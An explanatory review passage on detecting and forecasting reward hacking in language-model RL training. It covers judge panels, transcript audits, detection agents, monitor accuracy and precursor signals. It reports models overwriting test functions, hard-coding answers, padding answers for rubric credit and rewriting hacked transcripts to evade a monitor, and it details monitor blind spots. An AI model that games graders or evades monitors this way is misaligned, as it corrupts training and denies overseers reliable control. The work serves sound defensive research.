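With the weak judge, more than a third of the newly earned credit was already bad at the first check. A fixed alarm threshold of 30% would have triggered immediately, and one of 70% would never have triggered in the medical run. The useful signal was the rise from each run's starting level. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, supported the panel's results. The weak-judge policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

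The exploitation rate has a weakness as a continuing alarm because it could fall after a hack has completely taken over. Once the policy uses a trick in every answer, the training judge has already credited it, so it no longer counts as new. The rate stayed high in these runs, but a developer would also want to track the total share of wrongly credited criteria.

#### Failures that averages hide

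*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) measured how often averaging over prompts hides reward hacking, using policies about the size of GPT-2, 64 prompts and two AI judges. It compared each prompt's answers from successive checkpoints and counted a change as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while the main judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed hacking but the averages showed none at any checkpoint.

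The case for looking at individual prompts is sound, but these numbers support it only weakly. The judge scored each answer once, and any fall in its score counted, however small. Out of 1,920 changes, the reward model's score rose while the judge's fell in 127, and the reverse happened in 122. Both scores rose in 100 and both fell in 99. Counts this similar are roughly what we would expect if the scores moved independently, so many of the 127 may be noise. When Abahana ignored movements smaller than 0.2, the count for individual prompts fell from 127 to 86, and the count for averages from four to zero.

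Abahana also trained a model to predict these events from measurements taken beforehand, such as the scores, the answer length and how far the policy had drifted. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.821, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen hacking event above a randomly chosen other change 82% of the time. It was much less impressive as an alarm, because it caught 79% of the events but only one warning in six was right. Its training and test data also shared prompts and training runs, so it might do worse on a new run.

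The strongest predictor was a high previous score from the main judge. This may just be regression to the mean, since a score that is high partly by luck tends to be lower next time. Abahana recommends using the model to choose which prompts to examine more closely, which seems reasonable.

### Substitutes that need no labels

Several measures are meant to detect divergence without gold labels. The most familiar is disagreement within an ensemble. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and track how widely their scores spread on the current policy's answers. A wide spread suggests that the answers have moved beyond what the training data covers. Abahana used a version that needs less compute, which scores an answer several times with random parts of the reward model switched off, but the spread was among the weakest predictors of hacking. Ensemble disagreement also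 misses mistakes that all the members learned from the same raters.

*InfoRM* (2024) compresses the reward model's internal representation of each answer so that it keeps mainly the information that predicts people's preferences. In that compressed space, hacked answers lie far from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. The 2024 version summarized this in an index. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaced the index with the share of answers that are so far from the original ones that less than 1% of ordinary answers would be there by chance.

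If the statistical assumptions of Miao and colleagues hold, about 1% of answers from a policy that isn't hacking should be flagged as outliers, and a developer could feed the count of outliers into a cumulative sum. Miao and colleagues checked whether hacks appear as outliers on four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to decide which answers were hacks. But *InfoRM* found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation are not reliably hacks, so a developer has to adopt the paper's special reward model to get the alarm. A hack that resembles ordinary answers would presumably not appear as an outlier in either model's representation.

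In an evaluator stress test, a developer edits the policy's answers in ways that should not affect their score, such as deleting a sentence of self-praise, and checks whether the reward source scores them lower. If the drop grows during training, the policy is probably relying on the edited feature. This test would work well on the biases that Wang and colleagues planted in their judge, but only because somebody already knew what to delete.

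Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and then compute how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if the rubric were in its instructions. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

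That makes it a good guide to when a slow run has stopped improving. It is less suited to a sudden hack, because a peak is recognizable only after the curve has fallen, and 100 steps is longer than an entire fast take-off.

### When the gold estimate has the same blind spots

A gold estimate that misses some hacks still works well. If it missed four out of five at random in the illustration above, the alarm would sound at step 36, when the hack rate is 27%, instead of at step 18. The growth in hacking makes up for much of the lost sensitivity. But if the gold estimate gives the same trick a high score every time, as the proxy does, the two scores rise together and the alarm never sounds.

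Panels of AI judges reduce this risk by less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

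where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, where independent judges would almost never all fail together. Even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so the judges may do better on clearer material.

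*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence on other data, where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The average correlation was between 0.13 and 0.28 in most of its panels. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. With the correlations from both papers, a panel of three like Mahmoud and colleagues' would be equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.4 independent judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also require all three judges to reject a criterion, so an exploit that fools just one judge is not counted.

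Judges can also share a blind spot because they share instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three judges compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something and under 9% penalized faults, so a policy could score well by adding material. A gold judge that applies the training rubric would have missed these problems, so at least one check should judge overall quality without a rubric.

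The problem is worst when both the proxy and the gold estimate rest on human approval. The tianpan.co blog post *LLM-as-Judge Adversarial Failures* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which people checked a model's answers to questions before and after it was trained on human feedback. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The model had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. People made more mistakes on the trained model's answers even though they spent longer on them.

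Fresh labels from such raters would have shown rising approval, just as the reward model did, so no gap would have opened between them. Experts may do better, but that depends on whether they have information the raters lacked, such as the correct answer, the source document or a second camera angle on the robot hand. A developer can test this by mixing in some answers known to be wrong and counting how many the experts approve.

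### Small samples and worn-out checks

Held-out accuracy is noisy when measured on few questions. With 36 questions and a true accuracy near 25%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, as large as the entire drop in Verma's search agent. With 500 questions, it is about two points. One of Verma's comparisons ranked the results differently when repeated with 500 samples instead of 36. A drop on a small check is often a reason to check more rollouts before stopping anything.

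Small audits also provide little information about any one family of tasks. If a family makes up 5% of the tasks, a random sample of 100 rollouts will include only about five from it. Auditing every family separately takes more rollouts. With so many counts, some will look high by chance, so each family's alarm needs a higher threshold than a single overall alarm would.

A held-out check also loses value when developers use it to make choices. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 25%, and a developer measures each on 500 questions and keeps the best. If the measurement errors are independent, the chosen checkpoint's measured accuracy will average about 28.6%. The next unbiased measurement will then look like a decline, and might set off an alarm even though no hacking has occurred.

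Repeated selection can also hide real hacking. A developer who discards every run that fails the held-out check, and changes the recipe until one passes, will tend to keep runs whose hacks the check misses. This selection puts some of the same pressure on the policy as training against the check would, even though the policy receives no gradient from it.

Drawing new questions each time reduces this problem but makes the measurements noisier, since some of the change between checks comes from the different questions. A developer can keep one fixed set for the regular alarm and a second that is never used to choose checkpoints or recipes. The second set stays useful for longer if the developer uses it only occasionally, for instance before a release or after a repair.

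## Alarms from reading transcripts

A metric can only raise an alarm about something a developer thought to measure. People or AI models reading the policy's rollouts can notice a behavior nobody expected and name it, so whoever repairs the reward source knows what to fix.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example. The agents earned 0.02 points for each message they sent during the movement phases of a game, so they learned to send duplicates. An automated search for recurring patterns in the rollouts detected the duplicate messages. When the researchers read the rollouts themselves, they found that the agents were also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Comparing proxy and gold scores would not have revealed the duplicate entries, since neither score depended on them.

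Naming a hack is especially useful when many environments share a flaw. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use environments rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related hacking appeared in environments it had not trained on. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company then audited every environment in its computer-use mix and removed the affected ones from later runs. Staff could not have learned what to search for from a falling gold score. But the repair came too late for Mythos 5.1, which had already trained in the affected environments.

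### How a review works

Reviewers can read the latest high-scoring outputs, since training is reinforcing whatever they contain. Wang and colleagues recommend that a reviewer also look for a candidate shortcut, measure how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, find the stretch of training where it rises, and then read the outputs from that stretch closely. A convincing report shows that the behavior was rare before the rise, then spread, and still earned reward afterwards.

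A pass-or-fail verifier gives a successful hack the same score as a real solution, so reviewers should also read passes on tasks that the policy used to fail. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts chosen in several ways, and AI models screened training episodes for reward hacking.

The reviewer should save the rollouts that show reward hacking, along with their prompts, scores and training steps. Lu and colleagues accepted a repair only if the original exploit no longer worked, and the repairer can use a saved rollout to test this.

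People can recognize a known hack consistently. Five of the CHERRL researchers labelled the planted habit as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 responses from four of their runs, without seeing the training step or the score. Any two readers agreed 85% of the time on average, and readers split between "absent" and "dominant" on only one response. Because they knew which habit to look for, this is weak evidence of how well people discover an unknown one.

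AI reviewers can read far more transcripts than people can, but they tend to miss hacks that look like ordinary work. For its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. It was unreliable on hacks that did only the graded part of a task, and on one that stated a wrong answer confidently enough for an AI judge to accept it. In another case, it detected the behavior but described it as inefficient tool use, so a count of reward hacks would not have included it.

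### Why single transcripts are not enough

In one CHERRL run, the planted bias rewarded medical answers that ended by inviting more questions, with phrases such as "feel free". Many good answers end that way, so a reader would have no reason to object to any single one. By comparing early and late checkpoints, a reader can see the phrase spread from a few answers to most of them.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) measured how much comparing coding sessions helps AI models detect reward hacks. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 517 sessions, about half of them containing hacks, and had software engineers check them. Six models looked for the hacks, either one session at a time or in groups of up to ten. GPT-5.2, the best of them, improved from 45% with single sessions to 63% with groups on a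 score that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it read sessions one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read them in groups of ten.

All six models named the type of hack more accurately when more of the sessions in the group were honest. During take-off, a sample from the current policy may be mostly hacks, so adding outputs from an early checkpoint would presumably help by supplying honest examples, though the experiment did not use sessions from different training steps.

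Deshpande and colleagues also read the models' explanations to see why they missed hacks. The models often excused a hack because the user in the session had accepted the work, or because the coding agent had openly described its shortcut. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. They were much better at spotting tampered tests than at spotting leaked information or misused tools. The three best models agreed with each other 91% of the time, so a second AI reader would probably miss many of the same hacks. Newer models may well do better, since the models tested were the leading ones in January 2026.

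### CHERRL's detection agent

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to find when hacking starts, and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which hacking occurred. For each output, the agent receives the training step, the prompt, the text, the rubric and the total score. It does not receive the planted bonus, the score excluding that bonus, the rules that identify the habit or the reference onset. It therefore has roughly the information a developer would have in a real run.

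The agent can read and sample outputs, check for common signs of judge bias, run its own Python code and keep a record of its hypotheses. It usually starts by comparing early and late checkpoints. Once it suspects a shortcut, it counts how often the shortcut appears at intermediate checkpoints, narrows down where the count rises, and checks high-scoring outputs there. It then reports an onset step with its evidence, or nothing if no hypothesis holds up.

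Wang and colleagues compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, which had the same files but not the specialized tools. They also tested a chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the policy's written reasoning and its answer. The monitor judged three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and could not go back to look at others.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code with Opus | Claude Code with Haiku | Chain-of-thought monitor |
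|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68 to 79) | 75 | 90 | 101 | Missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91 to 95) | 86 | 110 | 100 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115 to 161) | 132 | 151 | 150 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301 to 443) | 383 | 121 | 331 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460 to 466) | 454 | 450 | 158 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478 to 492) | 482 | 470 | 490 | 332 |
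| Total distance from reference onsets | | 120 | 274 | 420 | 217 (three runs) |
| Total distance from ranges | | 11 | 224 | 329 | 172 (three runs) |

The best version of the detection agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-plus, missed none of the six. Its errors totaled 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, where the twelve threshold combinations differ by up to 142 steps. Measured against the ranges, its errors totaled 11 steps. Claude Code running on the same Qwen model had a total error of 198 steps, or 80 measured against the ranges, so the specialized search helped.

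The general agents were unreliable. With Opus, Claude Code dated the format hack 180 steps too early. With Haiku, it mistook longer answers for one of the self-praise hacks and dated that hack 302 steps too early. Rerunning the Opus version would not have exposed its mistake, because its estimates varied little across repeated tests.

The chain-of-thought monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, as did a second version that also received the score. In the lexical run, the habit was in 60% of answers by step 111, so the monitor must have read it many times. Small samples probably don't explain the miss, at least in that run.

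The detection agent was better at identifying when a hack started than what the hack was. It labelled the "feel free" hack as length inflation, even though it cited the phrase as evidence, and it labelled the blessing phrases in the tone run as padding with commentary. Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet estimated the start dates less accurately, with a total error of 269 steps, but it described both habits as formulaic closing remarks. Someone rewriting the judge's rubric would probably find Sonnet's report more useful.

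An exploratory version of the agent, which used an older model, compared mainly the first and last checkpoints. It correctly concluded that the policy was hacking, but without the intermediate checkpoints it dated the onset to step 631, the end of the run, instead of the reference onset at step 116. The main agent made similar mistakes when the researchers allowed it only a few tool calls.

### What a live alarm would need

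The CHERRL agent works on the log of a finished run, so it can study the hack at its most obvious and then trace it backwards. A reviewer during training can see only the beginning of the rise.

Suppose a behavior grows from 2% to 10% of outputs between two checkpoints. A reviewer who reads 50 outputs from each will find it about once in the first set and five times in the second. That could easily be chance, especially if the reviewer is looking for any difference. With 200 outputs from each, the expected counts are 4 and 20, which is hard to attribute to chance. But a person would need 33 hours to read all 400 at five minutes each, and a fast rise in hacking could be over by then. A live alarm therefore needs AI readers, with people checking what they report.

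The readers would also have to run at regular intervals and, as with online rubrics, compare the latest outputs with a fixed early set, not just with those from the previous checkpoint.

Developers would also need to know the agent's false alarm rate, which the evaluation couldn't measure because every run in it contained hacking. Wang and colleagues had two further runs without hacking, and testing the agent on those would have been a start.

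Once a reviewer has identified a behavior, a developer can often write a simple program to count it at every training step and feed the counts into a cumulative sum like the one in the previous section. Reviewers then have to find each behavior only once by reading transcripts.

### How accurate the monitor has to be

Wong, Engels and Nanda's benchmark of monitor-based interventions (2025–2026) offers the most direct evidence on monitor accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the final models hacked 79% of the time.

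They then tried several monitors, including a perfect one, copies of it with 10% or 30% of the verdicts flipped, and an AI judge (Claude Haiku 4.5). They used each monitor's verdicts either to penalize flagged rollouts or to drop them from the update. The judge's accuracy was about 67% on test examples but only about 50% during training. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, so most of its errors were false positives.

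Those false accusations make a rise in hacking much harder to detect. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of hacks, but one wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts and the other flags half. With 256 rollouts per step, the first raises about 26 flags when there is no hacking and 46 when a tenth of the rollouts are hacks. Its count varies by about 5 by chance, so the rise is easy to see. The second monitor goes from 128 flags to 138, but its count varies by about 8 by chance, so a developer would have to average over many steps to notice the rise.

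The benchmark also shows why a monitor needs testing on more than one run. Wong, Engels and Nanda ran each setting three times with different random seeds, and most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%. When they penalized rollouts using the monitor with 10% of its verdicts flipped, one of the three runs learned to hack, so the average rate of 15% was not close to the rate in any single run. A classifier that read the model's internal activity was only 80% accurate during training, yet none of its three penalty runs learned to hack. The classifier may detect something useful that its accuracy doesn't reflect, but with only three runs each, the difference could also be luck.

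### Alarm or penalty

Deng and colleagues point out that using a monitor's verdicts as a training penalty can teach a policy to hide its hacks rather than stop hacking. An alarm uses the same verdicts to prompt people to repair the reward source, and the policy's reward never depends on whether the monitor caught it.

A penalty also needs a better monitor than an alarm does. In one of Wong, Engels and Nanda's runs, the monitor caught 90% of hacks, which would have been ample for an alarm. But a successful hack scored 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, so hacks averaged 0.8 points. Hacking spread because most ordinary wrong answers scored only 0.5.

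The benchmark contains some signs of concealment. In runs where the policy learned to hack despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, the policy's answers grew unusually long, and the AI judge was much worse at long answers. These runs were too few to tell whether the policies were learning to evade the monitor.

To test how well its monitor withstands concealment, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught so that they would be harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When the model had up to ten attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe.

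Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. If it did, the policy would have far more than ten rounds to adapt, though it would receive only its reward, not the monitor's reasoning. Keeping a monitor separate from training also takes care. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalize what its models write in their reasoning, but a technical error gave the reward code access to that reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes.

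Retrying repairs until the alarm stops still selects, to some extent, for models whose problems the monitor misses, as repeated selection does with any held-out check. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why this effect is weaker than that of training against the monitor. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train a model to pass, and small changes are enough to fool the test, a passing model may still have only a 10% chance of being aligned. If they instead discard each model that fails and start again with another method, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

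The same reasoning applies to repairs of a reward source, but only if each attempt has an independent chance of working. One reader of the essay objected that attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If a team has misunderstood the hack, all its repairs may be useless. If each useless repair has a 10% chance of passing the monitor, seven attempts are more likely than not to produce one that passes. Developers also use each failure to design the next repair, which the essay acknowledges can lead to overfitting.

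Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping its monitors out of the repair process. When a monitor or an audit reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and try repairs against that test. Any new training data comes from a source separate from both the test and the monitor or audit that found the problem. The monitor then remains a fairly independent check on whether the repair worked.

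## Signals that rise before hacking does

An alarm that counts hacks can't go off until the policy hacks often enough to show up in the count. When hacking takes off over only tens of steps, that leaves little time to prepare a repair. In 2026, two groups of researchers looked for earlier warnings, one by questioning the policy about hacks during training and the other by simulating training runs before they started.

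Some early signals give little or no warning before hacking starts. The variance that Prime Intellect tracked peaks as hacking takes off, so it gives almost no lead time. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a detector that uses the model's gradients instead of its text. On one benchmark, it identified hacks from the earliest checkpoints, well before hacking became dominant at step 20. This shortens the detection delay, but the detector works only after the policy has begun to hack.

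### Questioning the policy

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competitive programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed on an incomplete test suite with three known holes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or tamper with the test framework's configuration file. The gold reward came from a complete test suite. A rollout counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

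At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of tasks with finished solutions, some honest and some hacked. They asked three questions about each solution:

- Does it correctly solve the task?
- Would a limited evaluator, such as an incomplete test suite, accept it?
- Is there a concrete way it could pass such an evaluator while failing the task?

The model saw no test results. Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and their labels agreed well with human annotators' labels. Because the solutions never changed, any change in the answers had to come from the model.

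The combined score is the share of the $n$ hacked solutions on which all three answers score at least 4:

$$\Phi_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[C_{i,t}\ge 4,\;P_{i,t}\ge 4,\;E_{i,t}\ge 4\right],$$

where $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the scores for correctness, the evaluator's verdict and the exploit at step $t$. The researchers also looked for the same three abilities in the model's internal activity just before it answered.

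| Signal | Step, from direct questions | Step, from internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicts the evaluator's verdict | 47 | 43 |
| Explains the exploit | 103 | 96 |
| Combined score passes 0.35 | 124 | |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 | |

Sustained hacking here means a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations. By this definition, the combined score preceded sustained hacking by about 40 steps. The internal signals came slightly earlier, but the researchers derived them from a checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common. A developer could use them during a live run only if they were derived from an earlier run.

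The first signal's long lead is less impressive than it looks, because the judges are instructed to reward a clear, well-justified assessment of whether a solution is correct, even if the assessment is wrong. At step 40, after this signal had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of the hacked solutions as correct. It is harder for a confidently wrong model to get a high combined score, because the model must also explain how the solution could pass while failing the task.

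#### Checkpoints that look quiet

Beigi and colleagues tested whether the combined score adds information beyond the current hack rate. They took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, sorted them by both measures, and looked up the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5% to 15% | Hack rate now 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
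| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints in the bottom left cell were hacking less than 5% of the time, but 20 steps later they averaged 37%. That is more than the checkpoints in the top right cell reached, even though those had started at 15% or above. The score therefore contains information that the current hack rate doesn't. However, the table covers only the checkpoints used to produce it, not new runs. The researchers also call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, meaning they chose it to describe curves they had already seen.

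The 40-step lead also depends on counting from a hack rate of 25%, which is late. The average hack rate was about 40% by step 180, and a smooth curve through the 25% and 40% points puts it at roughly 4% to 6% at step 124. The cumulative sum described earlier, with 100 audited rollouts per step, would then have raised an alarm between steps 120 and 130. On this estimate, the questions gave no more warning than a careful audit with a good gold check.

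But averaging over runs makes each rise look slower than it was, and the quiet checkpoints that reached 37% must have climbed much faster than the average curve. At their speed, the audit would have raised an alarm only about 14 steps before the hack rate reached 25%, about 25 steps later than the questions. Running both alarms on the same runs would show how much the questions add.

#### False alarms

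Developers also need to know how often the score rises without hacking following, but these runs offer little evidence on that. Beigi and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models and other model families. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a combined score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, so its low score matched its low rate of hacking. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in this comparison, 0.82, but hacked 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. The researchers suspect that its safety training suppressed hacks that it understood. Whatever the cause, a threshold tuned on one model may not suit another.

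OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a related signal in part of the reinforcement learning used to train o3. The model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded, rewarded or monitored, including on ordinary engineering tasks, yet the observed rate of successful reward hacking across the training environments stayed very low. This doesn't contradict Beigi and colleagues, because a model can think about a grader without knowing how to cheat it. But it suggests that an alarm triggered by talk of graders alone would have gone off while hacking was rare.

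False alarms are harmful partly because people learn to ignore alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags from automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A warning that comes before any hacking gives reviewers even less evidence to check, so it is presumably easier to dismiss.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

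Beigi and colleagues asked the model direct questions and found that about a third (32.7%) of the exploit recognition this revealed was absent from its written reasoning. Reading the policy's reasoning during training would be simpler than asking it three questions at every checkpoint, but it could miss some of that recognition.

The reasoning can also be sincere but wrong. In one sorting task, the model at step 40 returned an object that compares equal to anything and argued that this was a valid solution. Its reasoning expressed doubts by step 80, and by step 140 it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. A monitor looking for deliberate cheating would have found clear evidence only at step 140.

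EleutherAI found a similar order in a different kind of training. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of hacks, without reinforcement learning, and searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The first hacks looked like accidents, since 62.5% of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint had no such words anywhere in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later one.

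To get early warning of hacking, EleutherAI tried to estimate the hack rate while hacks were still too rare to observe. It trained a copy of the model to produce exploits, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and had the original model continue from them. It then counted the resulting exploits, weighting each by how likely the original model was to have written that opening. Most early hacks involved no exploit-minded reasoning, so the method missed the way they usually arose, and its early estimates of the hack rate were too low by factors of several hundred to about 100,000.

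The trend in those estimates was much more useful than their size. From the first few checkpoints, it ranked the kinds of exploit the model would later use more than 10% of the time above the rest, almost without error. EleutherAI warns that the task was unrealistically easy. There were only 16 cases, and separating them mostly meant distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on something else.

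Written reasoning may also become less informative as training goes on. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice that o3 was using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it. In one test scenario about falsifying logs, the share of samples with reasoning about oversight or reward fell from 54.9% late in this training to 2.7% in the deployed model. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about these things or only stopped writing them down.

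### Forecasting the onset before training

If the starting hack rate determined when hacking would take over, a developer could forecast onset by sampling the policy before training. Methods for measuring rare behavior already exist. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to misbehave on each prompt in a small set, then extends a line through the ten highest scores to predict the highest score in a much larger set. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, the forecast is sensitive to which prompts are in the small set. The forecast also assumes a fixed model, but each training step changes the policy.

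The coding runs of Deng and colleagues showed that the starting rate does not determine when hacking reaches 50%. They concluded that a forecast has to account for the whole recipe, meaning the starting model, the order of the training problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate. The forecast also has to be a range of dates, because repeated runs of the same recipe differ.

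#### How the simulator works

Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the language model entirely. For each training problem it stores three probabilities: that a rollout is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is something else. At each simulated step it picks the problems that the recipe would use and draws outcomes for them at random. It then updates the probabilities by

$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t),$$

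where $S_t$ holds the probabilities for every problem, $B_t$ is the batch of outcomes and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. In the working version, the update applies to the change in log-odds since the start of training, and each outcome counts according to how far its reward lies above or below the average for its problem, as in GRPO.

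The researchers' 325 real runs covered two sizes of Qwen3 model and two loopholes. One loophole was the self-written test function described earlier, and the other was example tests in the prompt that the model could pass by hard-coding the answers. The main test used only the test-function loophole. The researchers fitted the simulator to just ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one recipe, then forecast eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model with 100 simulated runs each. The table compares these forecasts with the predictions from five real runs mentioned earlier.

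| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss on the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack predicted better than five real runs because five runs are a small sample of a very variable process. Its 100 simulated runs average out the chance variation, and in this case the simulator's mistakes added less error than chance did in the five real runs. One recipe gave both methods an error of zero, which lowers both averages. Without it, the average error would be about 13% for SimHack and 27% for the real runs, so SimHack still does better.

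The advantage nearly disappears at the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has reached onset. A cautious developer would care more about this percentile than the median. The loss penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. An average loss of 0.079 corresponds to forecasts about 10% too late or nearly 40% too early. The five real runs did better on three of the eight recipes.

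#### What the recipe changes

Using more rollouts per problem and ordering problems from easy to hard both made hacking start earlier. Developers often order problems this way because it helps models learn. Deng and colleagues suggest that it groups the hard problems late in training, so honest successes become rare and compete less with hacks. The capped-reward experiments with Phi and Llama support that explanation.

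The researchers designed several candidate orderings by hand and kept the four that looked safest in simulation. These four delayed onset by 96.6% on average. In real training, the models also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. Two of the four simpler orderings used for comparison put easy or hack-prone problems first, so the gain over a plain random order may be smaller, and even a better ordering leaves the loophole open.

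SimHack can also help identify where to begin repairs, because the $\beta$ term shows which problems spread hacking most strongly to the rest. In the hard-coding runs, the top-ranked example was a program that returned memorized answers for three inputs and zero for everything else. Such blatant hard-coding was rare compared with ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually took over.

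### Using the time

A precursor alarm mainly gives a developer time to prepare. At the speed of Meta's largest *Llama 2* model, 40 steps take a little under four hours. In that time a developer could save a checkpoint, audit more rollouts, and write and test a patch for the exploit that the policy has learned to explain. Collecting and checking a new batch of human labels would usually take longer. The developer can't use the combined score to tell whether the patch worked, because in Beigi and colleagues' experiments the score stayed high even after a switch to the true reward had nearly stopped the hacking.

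A forecast helps the developer decide when to run a limited number of audits. Suppose a run will last 600 steps, with 20 audits available, and the simulated 20th percentile of onset is step 450. Evenly spaced audits would come every 30 steps. In the simple growth model, hacking takes about 46 steps to climb from 1% to 50%, so frequent audits should begin by about step 400, or nearer 350 to allow for a forecast that is 10% too late. Three audits in the first 350 steps would leave 17 for the last 250, or one about every 15 steps. The sparse early audits still matter, because one run in five would reach onset before step 450.

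This kind of schedule suits audits and code repairs better than collecting new labels for a reward model, because labels collected just before hacking rises sharply would still include too few hacks. The forecast also no longer applies after the first repair, since the loophole was still open during the reference runs.

If a developer already knows about an exploit, removing it before training would often be better than relying on either method to warn of it. A warning is useful when a known flaw is hard to remove everywhere, for instance when it appears in thousands of environments. Biases in human approval may be another such flaw, but neither group tested its method outside coding.

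### Exploits nobody has described

Neither kind of warning covers an exploit that developers haven't thought of. Beigi and colleagues' score requires showing the model examples of hacked solutions. SimHack needs reference runs that contain the exploit and a detector that recognizes it. If the detector misses the exploit, the simulator gets no data on how it spreads.

Doing reference runs on a small model first saves compute, but the small model may be unable to carry out an exploit that a larger one finds easily, so its runs may contain very little hacking to learn from. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely hacked, while the 7-billion-parameter model did so 48% of the time.

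Signals may carry over from one exploit to another. When Beigi and colleagues derived their internal signals from some of the three exploit families and tested them on another, the signals still separated high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones well. But all three families fool the same test framework, and the notes to "the reviewer" that alerted Anthropic to trouble in the Mythos Preview run had little in common with these exploits.

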